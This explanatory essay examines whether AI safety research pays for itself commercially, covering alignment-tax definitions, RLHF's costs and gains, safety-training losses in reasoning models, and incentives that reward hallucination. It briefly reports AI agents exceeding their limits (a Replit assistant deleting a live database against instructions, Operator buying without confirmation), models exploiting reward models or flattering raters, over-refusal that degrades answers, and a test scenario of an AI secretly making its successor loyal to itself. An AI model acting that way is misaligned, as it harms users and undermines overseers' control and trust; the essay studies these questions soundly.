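# Does AI Safety Research Pay for Itself Through More Reliable Products?

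## What it means for safety research to pay for itself

AI safety research aims to stop AI systems from causing harm, whether through their own faults or through misuse. Developers, the companies that train large AI models (such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), do a good deal of this work in-house, and governments and philanthropists fund more. Some of it also improves the product. For example, a training method that stops a coding assistant from deleting files its user wanted to keep prevents harm and gives that user one less reason to cancel the subscription.

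Whether the commercial gain covers the cost of the research matters mainly because it determines who has to act. If a piece of safety research raises profits, a developer that understands its own business will do it unasked, and a foundation that pays for it has probably funded work that would have happened anyway. If the research loses money, the developer has a reason to skip it, and somebody else must pay for it or require it by law. A developer that cares only about profit will also skip profitable research if the same engineers and chips would make more money on another project.

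### Safety and reliability

Reliability is how consistently a system does what its user asked, correctly and without unwanted side effects. It overlaps with safety, but a system can have one without the other. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, gives an example of each case, drawing on the engineer Nancy Leveson's work on accidents in software-based systems. A facial recognition system can work almost perfectly, and its accuracy makes it more dangerous when people use it to persecute a group. AI weather forecasts in aviation are wrong fairly often, yet flights stay safe because crews get real-time measurements and train for sudden weather changes. Bad forecasts may still cost an airline money, so it might well pay for better ones even though they would add little to safety.

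Reliability also differs from capability, which is what a system can do at its best. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) drew on aviation, nuclear power and car engineering to divide the reliability of AI agents (systems that act on a task rather than only answer questions) into four parts: consistency, robustness to small changes in conditions, predictability of failure, and limits on the harm failures cause. They tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that accuracy had improved much more than reliability over two years of releases.

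One of Rabanser and colleagues' measures shows that an agent can be consistent without being successful. If an agent runs the same task many times and succeeds in a share p of the runs, its consistency score for that task is (2p − 1)². An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, one that succeeds 90% of the time scores 0.64, and one that always fails scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds. Consistency alone is therefore no use to a buyer, who also wants the right result. Rabanser and colleagues keep their harm measure out of the overall average because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic in the remaining 1% would otherwise look fine.

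Safety research is most likely to pay for itself where safety and reliability overlap. The incidents that Rabanser and colleagues list include a Replit coding assistant deleting a live database against instructions, OpenAI's Operator agent buying something without the user's confirmation, and a New York City government chatbot giving businesses illegal advice. Each incident was both a harm and a product failure.

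### Four ways a developer can gain

A developer's private return on a project is what it gains before subtracting the project's cost. The most obvious source is more sales, or higher prices for the same sales. Anthropic surveyed more than 80,000 people worldwide, and they most often raised unreliability as a concern about AI, including the chore of checking a model's answers. This is fairly weak evidence of demand, because people who name a worry in a survey may not be willing to pay much more for a product that addresses it.

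A safer product also means fewer losses from accidents and lawsuits. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models this with competing travel agencies that use a chatbot for customer service. When a customer asks about cancelling a booking, the chatbot gives unqualified legal advice, and the agency's reputation suffers. Each agency's profit is its sales minus production costs, the costs of safety accidents (lost reputation and fines), the fee it pays the developer for the AI model, and its own spending on safety. In the basic version, the agency bears the accident costs, so the developer gains from safety only to the extent that a safer AI model lets it charge a higher fee.

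Developers can also take losses directly. Anthropic warned in its October 2026 IPO filing that people could sue the company over harm its models cause, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Companies routinely list every risk they can think of in these filings, so the warning suggests only that Anthropic considers such losses possible and doesn't indicate their size.

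Safety research can also pay for itself less visibly, by lowering running costs. A developer can compensate for an unreliable model by having it answer each question several times and keeping the best answer, which uses more computing power. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, written around the turn of 2023 by Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, proposes measuring lost performance by the extra computing needed to make up for it. If a model needs two attempts at every task to match its rival's one, its computing cost is 100% higher. If it needs four attempts on a tenth of its tasks and one on the rest, it averages 1.3 attempts per task, an extra cost of 30%. (Leike's post gives 40% for this case, which counts the first attempt that every task needs anyway.) A technique that made the first attempt good enough would save that 30%. With a flat subscription, the developer keeps the saving. If customers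 pay by the amount of text the model produces, they get most of it, and the developer benefits only if they then buy more.

The last source is permission to sell, because some buyers and regulators demand proof of safety before they let a product in. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for instance, works to a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. A developer without the required evidence can't enter such a market, so research that produces the evidence can be worth as much as all the sales that follow. In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety level raises spending on safety, but a strict one lowers profits and can drive the developer out of the market.

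The value of more safety research depends on how much the developer has already done. Tsoy assumes that accident costs fall with the amount of safety training data n in proportion to 1/n^β, where β describes how easily the model learns. If β = 0.5, for example, going from 100,000 training examples to 400,000 halves accident costs, but adding another 300,000 removes only about an eighth of the original costs. The first batch might pay for itself many times over and the second not at all, so it makes more sense to ask whether the next project will pay for itself than whether safety research as a whole does. Tsoy's analysis also covers only lower-impact errors, the kind that more data reliably reduces, and leaves out catastrophes.

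### Alignment taxes and windfalls

People in the field usually call the cost side the "alignment tax", or sometimes the "safety tax". A system is aligned if it behaves as the people responsible for it intend, and *Alignment Tax*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, defines the tax as the extra cost of an aligned system compared with an unaligned one. The tax can include developer time, computing power and lost performance as well as money. It can range from zero, where nobody has a reason to release the unaligned version, to the point where alignment destroys all of the system's usefulness. Leike divides the tax into lost performance, development expense, and the delay before release, while customers who would have paid for the unaligned model are waiting.

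Experimental papers tend to use a narrower definition. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), a paper on safety training for models that reason step by step, defines the tax as the drop in the model's reasoning score after that training, or zero if there is no drop. In other words:

tax = max(0, score before − score after)

The formula leaves out salaries, computing bills and months of delay, so a method can have zero tax and still be expensive. A model that improves also gets a tax of zero, so the formula doesn't show any commercial gain.

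Such gains seem to occur for at least some methods. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, concludes that the evidence on these trade-offs supports measuring safety and usefulness together rather than assuming an unavoidable loss. *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) goes further and argues that some safety techniques make a system more capable.

James Brady of Elicit, a company that makes an AI research assistant, distinguishes two kinds of investment that a company expects to help align very powerful future AI. An alignment tax lowers the company's profit over the next 3 to 12 months, while an alignment windfall raises it. The usual example of a windfall is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly.

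This definition is more useful for deciding who should pay, because companies act on profit rather than benchmark scores. But the result depends heavily on the length of the window. Research that costs $2 million this year and prevents a $20 million lawsuit in three years counts as a tax, although a patient company would gladly fund it. The window probably describes how a startup short of cash behaves, but it fits a large developer less well.

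A second problem is that a project can raise profit and still be a poor use of the money. A commenter on *The case for a negative alignment tax* argued that if a developer knows a cheaper way to increase capability, money spent on alignment is still a tax, even if the alignment work also increases capability. The essay's reply was that some alignment techniques might be the most cost-effective way to improve certain capabilities. That may be true of particular techniques, but checking it requires comparing each one with the alternatives.

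### Three tests

"Paying for itself" can therefore mean several things, which we can distinguish with some notation. Let C be the cost of a safety project and G its private return, after subtracting any usefulness the product loses. Let A be the opportunity cost, meaning the net return on the best other use of the same staff, computing power and time. Let E be the project's benefit to outsiders, who neither make nor buy the product, and F the alternative's benefit to them (negative if it harms them). All of these are best estimates made in advance, in today's money.

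- The project breaks even if G ≥ C.
- It covers its opportunity cost if G − C ≥ A.
- It is worth doing for society if G − C + E > A + F.

Brady's windfall is roughly a project that passes the first test within a year. A developer that wants to maximise profit applies the second test, while the third matters to a government or a philanthropist. The third test is slightly simplified, because customers often gain more from a product than they pay for it, and a full accounting would add that surplus to both sides.

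In an invented example, a safety project costs $10 million, brings the developer $14 million, and spares outsiders $30 million of harm. The same team could instead build a feature that nets $9 million and has no effect on outsiders.

| $ million | Safety project | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Net return to the developer | 14 − 10 = 4 | 9 |
| Benefit to outsiders | 30 | 0 |
| Total for society | 34 | 9 |

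The project earns $4 million more than it costs. The developer still rejects it, because choosing it would mean giving up $5 million. Society would gain $25 million if the developer switched to the project.

With a subsidy of $5 million, the developer nets $9 million either way, so any larger subsidy makes the project the more profitable choice. The subsidy only moves money from the funder to the developer, so society's gain is still $25 million, ignoring the cost of raising and administering the funds. Paying the project's full $10 million cost would also work, but it would give the developer about $5 million more than necessary.

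The funder in this example also doesn't need to know that E is $30 million, because the switch benefits society as long as E exceeds the developer's $5 million shortfall. That helps because E is usually the hardest of these quantities to estimate. Some of G eventually appears in the developer's accounts, but there is no financial record of a harm that didn't happen.

The project doesn't have to break even to pass the third test either. If it earned the developer nothing, its total for society would be −10 + 30 = $20 million, still well above the alternative's $9 million, but it would need a subsidy of $19 million.

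### Advantage or handicap

One view is that safety is a commercial advantage. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, told business students in May 2026 that "It's actually really good for business to be safe" (*Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei urges students to combine innovation with responsibility*, The Stanford Daily, 2026). Her brother Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has argued that businesses want models they can easily control and understand (*Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO*, Semafor, 2025). Ralston's *How profits can drive AI safety* cites air travel and the $300 billion cybersecurity industry as cases where safety created the trust needed for growth. The opposing view is that safety is a competitive disadvantage. Leike wrote that where rivals have similar models and customers can switch easily, even a 10% loss of performance might be prohibitive. Dario Amodei has also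 described Anthropic as under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure", which its safety work makes harder to bear (Fortune, 2026). In February 2026 the company loosened its core safety policy, and in the same week the Pentagon threatened to cancel a $200 million contract unless Anthropic dropped its restrictions on use (Eadicicco and Goldman, *What the Anthropic AI safety saga is really all about*, 2026).

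The people on the first side have a commercial interest in their claims, since the Amodeis run a company that markets itself on safety and Ralston's fund invests in safety startups. Their claims are still plausible when safety means a model that follows instructions, which nearly every customer wants, but much less plausible when it means a delay or a restriction that a customer wants removed. Ralston concedes that profit alone is unlikely to solve the most serious dangers, and Daniela Amodei said in the same talk that it is uncomfortable to make customers wait for a model while the company deals with security problems. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz interprets the company's share filing to mean that it will slow its development only if the whole industry does. A developer would behave this way if slowing down failed the second test while its rivals continued,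 but passed once they slowed down too.

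## Training on human feedback: a safety method that made a better product

RLHF, the usual example of an alignment windfall, began as a safety project, and the leading developers have all adopted it in some form. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as possible, so somebody first has to define what earns the reward. That is easy for a video game with a score but hard for a task such as cleaning a table, where a robot may score well on a simple formula without doing what its owner wants. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) linked this difficulty to wider concerns about AI systems pursuing the wrong objectives. Their solution was to learn the reward from people's choices. The team came from OpenAI and DeepMind and included Dario Amodei.

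Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or a game-playing program, and chose the better one. Each choice took three to five seconds. The system learned most of the tasks from between half an hour and five hours of this work, and a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of it. The low cost was important because most machine learning researchers before 2017 thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements, as Christiano (2023) recalled in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*.

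### How it works

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT. GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word of web text, which isn't the same as doing what a user asks. When asked in French for a story about a time-travelling frog, it produced more requests for stories.

About 40 contractors first wrote examples of good answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This step, supervised fine-tuning, gave the model a reasonable starting point. RLHF proper then had three steps:

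1. **Collect comparisons.** For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so four answers give 6 and nine give 36.
2. **Train a reward model.** A second model reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a score r. Training adjusts the scores until they predict the contractors' choices as well as possible.
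3. **Train the language model against the reward model.** The language model answers about 31,000 more prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. No human needs to read these answers.

The second step uses a formula that resembles the Elo rating system in chess:

P(a person prefers A to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If answer A scores one point more than answer B, the formula predicts that a person will prefer A 73% of the time. With a gap of two points, it predicts 88%.

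The third step needs a safeguard, because the reward model only approximates people's judgement and the language model can learn to exploit its mistakes. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty from each score:

reward = r − β × log(p_new / p_old)

Here p_new is the probability that the model gives to its answer, p_old is the probability it gave before this step began, and β sets the size of the penalty. An answer that the earlier model would hardly ever have written needs a much higher score to offset the penalty. The penalty can't correct errors in the contractors' judgement. They agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, and raters sometimes reward flattery.

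### What OpenAI gained and lost

Raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, give or take 3 points. Giving GPT-3 a carefully chosen prompt with examples reduced this to 71%.

Training the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, about 1.6% of the 3,640 used for GPT-3 itself. (A petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine that does a million billion calculations per second.) The small InstructGPT model could also have reduced running costs, since the computing needed to write a word grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. But it couldn't have replaced GPT-3 for every task. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a passage, it scored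 55%, compared with 78% for GPT-3.

Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on aligning existing models, as they had done with RLHF, was more cost-effective than training larger ones. Their evidence is raters' preferences rather than revenue, and their computing figures leave out salaries and the contractors' pay. Many of the test prompts also came from people who were already using earlier versions of InstructGPT. But the preference for InstructGPT held on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, and among raters who had produced none of the training data. The conclusion is probably right, because RLHF's computing bill was so small relative to GPT-3's.

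RLHF also made the model worse at some standard tests. The following scores are for the largest models, without worked examples in the prompt. The tests use different scales, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

| Test | GPT-3 | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining data |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (sensible continuations) | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| SQuAD v2 (reading comprehension) | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
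| French to English translation | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |

The last column shows the results when OpenAI also kept training the model to predict ordinary text from GPT-3's original data while training it against the reward model. This recovered more than three quarters of the lost performance on SQuAD and about two thirds in translation, but hardly helped on DROP. It had little effect on raters' preferences.

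These losses probably hurt OpenAI less than the table suggests, because about 57% of customers' requests were for open-ended writing or brainstorming and only about 18% were for classification or question answering.

### Whether later safety training is as cheap

Later studies of RLHF also found losses in translation, reading comprehension and question answering, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), and the remedies usually left a small loss. A more serious problem appeared with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 safety examples. One set, DirectRefusal, paired harmful questions with a short fixed thought and a refusal. The other, SafeChain, included long chains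 of reasoning. They measured the model's average accuracy on three science and mathematics tests, and the share of harmful questions it answered harmfully.

| Version of the model | Reasoning accuracy (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| After adding DirectRefusal | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| After adding SafeChain | 56.3 | 30.8 |

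DirectRefusal almost eliminated the harmful answers, but it left the model worse at reasoning than before its reasoning training. SafeChain removed about half of the harmful answers and lowered the reasoning score by only 7 points. Both cost little to run, with DirectRefusal taking ten minutes on eight high-end chips and SafeChain taking fifteen. The drawback was almost entirely lost usefulness, which a developer's computing bill would not show.

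This loss is closer to a worst case than to what a careful developer should expect. Huang and colleagues added safety training as a separate last stage with no ordinary data mixed in, although OpenAI had used mixing to reduce similar losses in 2022. Their measure of harm is also rather strict. One question they count as harmful asks for a Spanish swear word, and few customers would pay extra for a model that refuses to answer it. Still, two other reasoning models showed the same pattern, each losing about 15 points on a graduate-level science test after DirectRefusal training.

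Several groups have since reduced the loss. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspected that the damage came from training a model on text in another model's style, so they had the model rewrite each safety example in its own words before training on it. With standard DirectRefusal training, the average reasoning accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model fell from 57.8% to 18.5%. With rewritten examples, it fell only to 48.7%, though the average safety score was 96.3%, compared with 99.5% for standard training. On two other sets of safety examples, reasoning accuracy still fell by about 14 and 16 points with rewriting.

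Orthogonal gradient projection changes the training step instead of the data. Training adjusts a model's parameters a little at a time, in whichever direction most improves its performance on the current examples. A direction that improves refusals may also damage other skills. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, used a small sample of general tasks to estimate which directions affect general skills, and then removed those directions from each safety update g:

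g′ = g − Σ (g · u_j) u_j

The u_j are unit vectors, at right angles to each other, that span the estimated skill directions. If g is (3, 4) and the only skill direction is (1, 0), the update becomes (0, 4). Such an update would leave performance on the sampled tasks unchanged if the step were infinitely small. Real steps are larger, so some damage remains.

A 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family scored 64.3% on an instruction-following test before safety training, 51.9% after ordinary safety training, and 64.0% after safety training with projection. A Llama model from Meta fell from 67.3% to 43.3% with ordinary safety training. With projection it scored 57.7%, recovering only part of the loss, and it gave up some of its safety gains. In one comparison, projection made training about 60% longer, though mixing in general data took even longer.

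Sun and colleagues also report that projection raised the Qwen model's average percentage change over ten safety and capability tests from 34.0 to 42.7. About 7.5 points of that increase come from a single test of factual recall, where the model answered 3.0% of questions correctly instead of 0.5%. They warn against relying on the average alone, and the instruction-following result is much better evidence that the method works.

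Another approach adds safety material much earlier. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on text that was about 1% invented documents in which AI systems behave well in high-stakes situations. They asked each model what an AI assistant would do in various scenarios. The share of misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9%, and average performance on seven capability tests fell by at most 4 percentage points. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of this training produced most of the benefit.

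A 4-point loss is small by the standards of this research, but the commercial gain may also be small. One scenario tests whether an AI would secretly make its successor loyal to itself, which most customers don't currently worry about when they choose a model. So even a small loss from alignment pretraining can outweigh the commercial gain.

The experiments from *Safety Tax* onwards used open models with at most 32 billion parameters. They indicate that developers can avoid much of the loss, but they don't show how large the loss is for the leading developers. The problem also isn't fully solved, and in November 2026 *SAVeR²* proposed another remedy, which trains on moderately difficult safety examples and uses rewards that can be checked automatically.

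### What benchmark comparisons leave out

A developer that judges a method only by benchmarks can reject a change its customers want. Plain RLHF, for example, lowered GPT-3's scores on several tests, yet raters strongly preferred the resulting model.

The error can also go the other way, because ordinary test questions rarely trigger a model's safety behaviour. A model may do as well as ever at algebra and still give poor answers to innocent questions that sound dangerous. Yoon, Park and Ritter tested this in *Who Pays More for Safety?* (August 2026), using harmless questions designed to sound sensitive. They put the questions to four open models, and to versions of the same models without the safety behaviour, in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. An AI judge decided which version's answer was more helpful. They define the safety cost in a language as the share of comparisons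 that the version without safety behaviour wins.

Safety behaviour generally reduced the models' usefulness more in the other languages than in English, and speakers of most of these languages also got less protection. Chinese speakers got nearly the same protection as English speakers, but most of the models still lost more usefulness in Chinese. Qwen3 seemed to lose little usefulness in some languages only because its safety behaviour often failed to engage there.

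Refusals explained most of the gap on the hardest set of questions. On the other two sets, the models with safety behaviour refused barely more often, but their answers tended to be less complete and less practical. A developer that counts only refusals would miss this loss, and one that tests only in English would miss even more of it.

The results don't measure the loss in money. If two versions were equally good, each would still win about half of the comparisons that weren't ties, so the differences between languages are more informative than the figure for any one language. The questions are also much closer than typical requests to the boundary of what models refuse, so the average customer loses less than these figures might suggest. But a customer who often asks about medicines or computer security could lose a lot.

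### Whether the alignment tax can be negative

*The case for a negative alignment tax*, an essay by AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, argues that companies will keep building more capable AI whatever safety researchers do, so the safety techniques most likely to be adopted are those that also improve the product. Its main example is RLHF. It points out that GPT-4 is both safer and far more useful than the version before RLHF and related training. Its second example is OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which did four times better than its predecessor on a test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules). AE Studio attributes this to rewarding each step of the model's reasoning rather than only the final answer, but, as one commenter noted, OpenAI's public documentation doesn't confirm that it trained o1 this way.

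The RLHF example has a different problem because the training combines two things. It teaches a model to answer questions, which makes the model more useful and probably more dangerous in the wrong hands. It also teaches the model to refuse dangerous questions, which makes it safer and slightly less useful. If the gain in usefulness is much larger than the loss, RLHF improves the product even though its safety part doesn't. To isolate the effect of the safety part, one would compare RLHF for helpfulness alone with RLHF for both helpfulness and safety.

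InstructGPT comes fairly close to the helpfulness-only version. During training, OpenAI told contractors to put helpfulness to the user first, even if the request was potentially harmful. Raters much preferred its answers on customers' tasks, but the safety results were mixed. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should draw only on the supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. When the prompt asked for respectful language, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request it produced no fewer, and when the prompt asked for offensive language it was more toxic than GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that its greatest limitation may be that it usually follows instructions even when this could cause real harm.

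Most of the commercial gain from RLHF came from better quality. That improvement counts as alignment if alignment means doing what the user intends, and the drop in made-up information helped both safety and sales. But there is little sign that the original method protected people other than the user, and it gave users with bad intentions a more obedient tool. Huang and colleagues found their large losses in a different kind of training, which teaches a model to refuse.

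AE Studio replied to this kind of objection that some techniques invented for safety might improve a product so much that even a purely profit-seeking company would have to adopt them. That is a reasonable way to predict what companies will do, and RLHF fits it. The distinction still matters to a funder, because a developer will pay for helpfulness training anyway and might neglect the refusals. Another commenter pointed out, and AE Studio agreed, that a dangerous system could remain easier to build than a safe one even if alignment work improves products on average.

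### Whether RLHF sped up AI

A safety method that makes AI more profitable may also attract investment and hasten the dangers that worried its inventors. It could then harm outsiders on balance, even though the developer and its customers gain. Critics have made this objection to RLHF in particular. Christiano, who led OpenAI's work on RLHF for part of the period from 2017 to 2020, responded in January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT.

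His main reply was that RLHF wasn't very important to revenue at that point, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He also argued that the more valuable RLHF became, the more certain it was that companies would develop it themselves. He added that holding back useful methods would hide how capable the models already were, and lead to faster and more abrupt progress once people noticed. He guessed that all his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

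In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one reader argued that RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano gave more credit to ChatGPT's easy-to-use chat interface and to improvements in the underlying model that the public hadn't yet noticed. He was willing to accept the $10 billion figure as a share of the total the reader had in mind, $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so they disagreed less about the investment than it first seemed. He estimated that releasing ChatGPT brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks, while the reader estimated eight to sixteen. RLHF would be responsible for only part of either figure.

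The InstructGPT study has some evidence on whether imitation would have worked nearly as well. About 73% of the time, raters preferred InstructGPT to a model trained only to imitate the contractors' answers. This is a larger advantage than "nearly as well" suggests, although a better set of example answers might have narrowed it. The reader also cited Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, which apparently lacked RLHF and behaved too badly to be a viable product. That is weak evidence, because the claim about its training was an outsider's guess and the chatbot had other faults that suggested poor training in general.

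Companies would probably have found RLHF before long. Researchers had been training simple systems on human feedback since at least 2009, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledged in their 2017 paper, and companies had a much stronger commercial reason to try it on language models once GPT-3 existed. The reader objected that the only other developer with its own RLHF programme was Anthropic, where many of the same people worked. Christiano thought the OpenAI team behind ChatGPT would have developed RLHF or something equally good. Neither argument settles how long the delay would have been, but a delay of several years after GPT-3 seems hard to believe given how much raters preferred the results.

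Another commenter concluded that if companies would have done RLHF anyway, the safety researchers' work on it made no difference. Christiano replied that doing things sooner matters, and that this is the main effect of most research. By the same reasoning, both the benefit and the harm depend on the length of the head start. He hoped the head start would let researchers begin earlier on harder problems, such as supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily judge. He also conceded that much of the follow-up research had not worked well on GPT-3, and that some of it needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected. Some of the head start therefore did little for safety, since researchers had to wait for larger models anyway.

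## Invented facts: why accuracy sells but guessing persists

RLHF made OpenAI's model less likely to hallucinate, or present false statements as fact, but it didn't eliminate the problem. Reducing hallucinations makes a model both safer and more useful, so research that does this seems likely to pay for itself. But a developer that reduces them can fall in the rankings, because most of the tests that rank models reward guessing.

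### Why models invent facts

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains how models come to invent facts and why the problem persists after later training. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI. The researchers asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation. Each gave a confident answer, but none got the title or the year right.

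The problem starts in pretraining, where a model learns to imitate a huge amount of text. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns that recur constantly. But a model that never saw a stranger's birthday can't work it out from patterns. It has still learned what a sentence about a birthday looks like, so it produces a plausible date.

Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing writing with sorting. Suppose someone mixes true statements half and half with random false ones and asks a model to separate them. Any language model can do this by accepting the statements to which it gives a high enough probability. They prove that

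error rate when answering ≥ 2 × (error rate when sorting) − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of valid answers to a question and E is the number of wrong ones. A birthday has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones, so V/E is about 0.5%. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the real frequencies, and pretraining tends to push it close to zero. A model that misclassifies 10% of birthday claims would therefore give a false date at least 19.5% of the time, minus δ.

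A related result predicts the error rate from the training text. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen once to estimate the share not yet seen. Models rarely get capital cities wrong, because every capital appears many times in the text.

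Some hallucinations occur instead because the model is badly suited to the task. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered "2" or "3", probably because it handles text in chunks rather than letters. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, which spells the word out first, counts letters reliably.

Hallucination is still avoidable in a finished product. A program that looked up answers in a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Later training could move a model towards admitting when it doesn't know, but developers have a reason not to push this very far.

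### Why guessing wins on tests

Most tests of AI models give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so leaving a question blank scores the same as getting it wrong. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades answers from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing invented facts.

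The remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. If a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above t, a wrong answer has to cost t/(1 − t) points. For a threshold of 75%, that is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 preprint misprints this as 2.) A model that is 60% sure of its answer then faces the following choice:

| Scoring | Expected score if it answers | Score if it abstains | Better choice |
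|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.6 | 0 | Answer |
| Wrong answers cost 3 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 | 0 | Abstain |

With no penalty, any chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile, even a 1-in-365 guess at a birthday.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's small models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 52%. o4-mini ranks slightly higher on accuracy, although it made almost three times as many errors. If a correct answer earned one point and an incorrect answer lost three, o4-mini would score −201 per hundred questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini −56, both worse than the zero a model would get by abstaining on every question.

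A developer considering a specific fix faces the same conflict. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, had four leading models answer each SimpleQA question twice and then judge whether the two answers agreed. If they did, the model gave the first answer. Otherwise, it abstained. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores.

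| Model | Right before (%) | Wrong before (%) | Right after (%) | Wrong after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 71 | 28 | 61 | 9 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 49 | 44 | 42 | 14 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 49 | 47 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 37 | 30 | 34 | 20 |

The fix removed about two thirds of the errors in three of the models and one third in the fourth. It also lowered every model's accuracy and at least doubled the number of answers the model had to write.

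### Who pays for fewer errors

Whether that trade saves money depends on how much a wrong answer costs. Suppose a company uses Gemini 3 Pro to answer customers, and its staff handle the questions the model declines. At the rates in the table, the fix prevents 19 wrong answers per hundred questions but sends staff about 29 more questions. If a staff answer costs $5 and a wrong answer costs $50, the bill per hundred questions falls from $1,405 to $600, not counting the extra computing. If a wrong answer costs only $5, the bill rises from $145 to $195. The fix saves money when a wrong answer costs more than about 1.5 times as much as a staff answer. Real customer questions are much easier than SimpleQA's, so these rates are only illustrative.

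Air Canada had to compensate a customer for its chatbot's incorrect advice in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), a decision by a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, the chatbot suggested that Moffatt could book a flight and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days, but the airline's website ruled out applications after travel. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot told customers, which Rivers called "a remarkable submission". He ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, which included C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

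The case is weaker evidence about hallucination than its fame suggests. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, so the mistake may have come from an outdated script rather than a language model. The sum is also trivial for an airline. Commercially, it matters more that the airline bore the cost, like the travel agencies in Tsoy's model. A developer would therefore gain from preventing such an error mainly by charging higher fees.

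Another sign of demand comes from legal work. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a test that Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models for buyers, built with the legal AI firm Harvey. A piece of legal work gets no credit if it contains a single material hallucination, even if it meets every other criterion. Lawyers presumably want this because one invented fact can force them to recheck the whole document. But neither the test nor the tribunal's decision shows how much more a business would pay for a more accurate model, and the case for a large premium rests mostly on arithmetic like that above.

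Consumers probably have weaker reasons to pay for a chatbot that admits when it doesn't know. They often can't tell an invented answer from a correct one right away, while "I don't know" is an obvious failure. They also have no staff to take over when the chatbot doesn't answer. A developer could therefore lose subscribers by making its chatbot more honest, particularly if a rival's chatbot always has an answer. This is plausible, but the results above don't test it because they measure accuracy, not cancelled subscriptions. WildBench provides some evidence, since its tasks come from real users, but a language model grades the answers. Still, a consumer who acts on a false answer about a medicine would certainly have preferred no answer.

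### Error rates in late 2026

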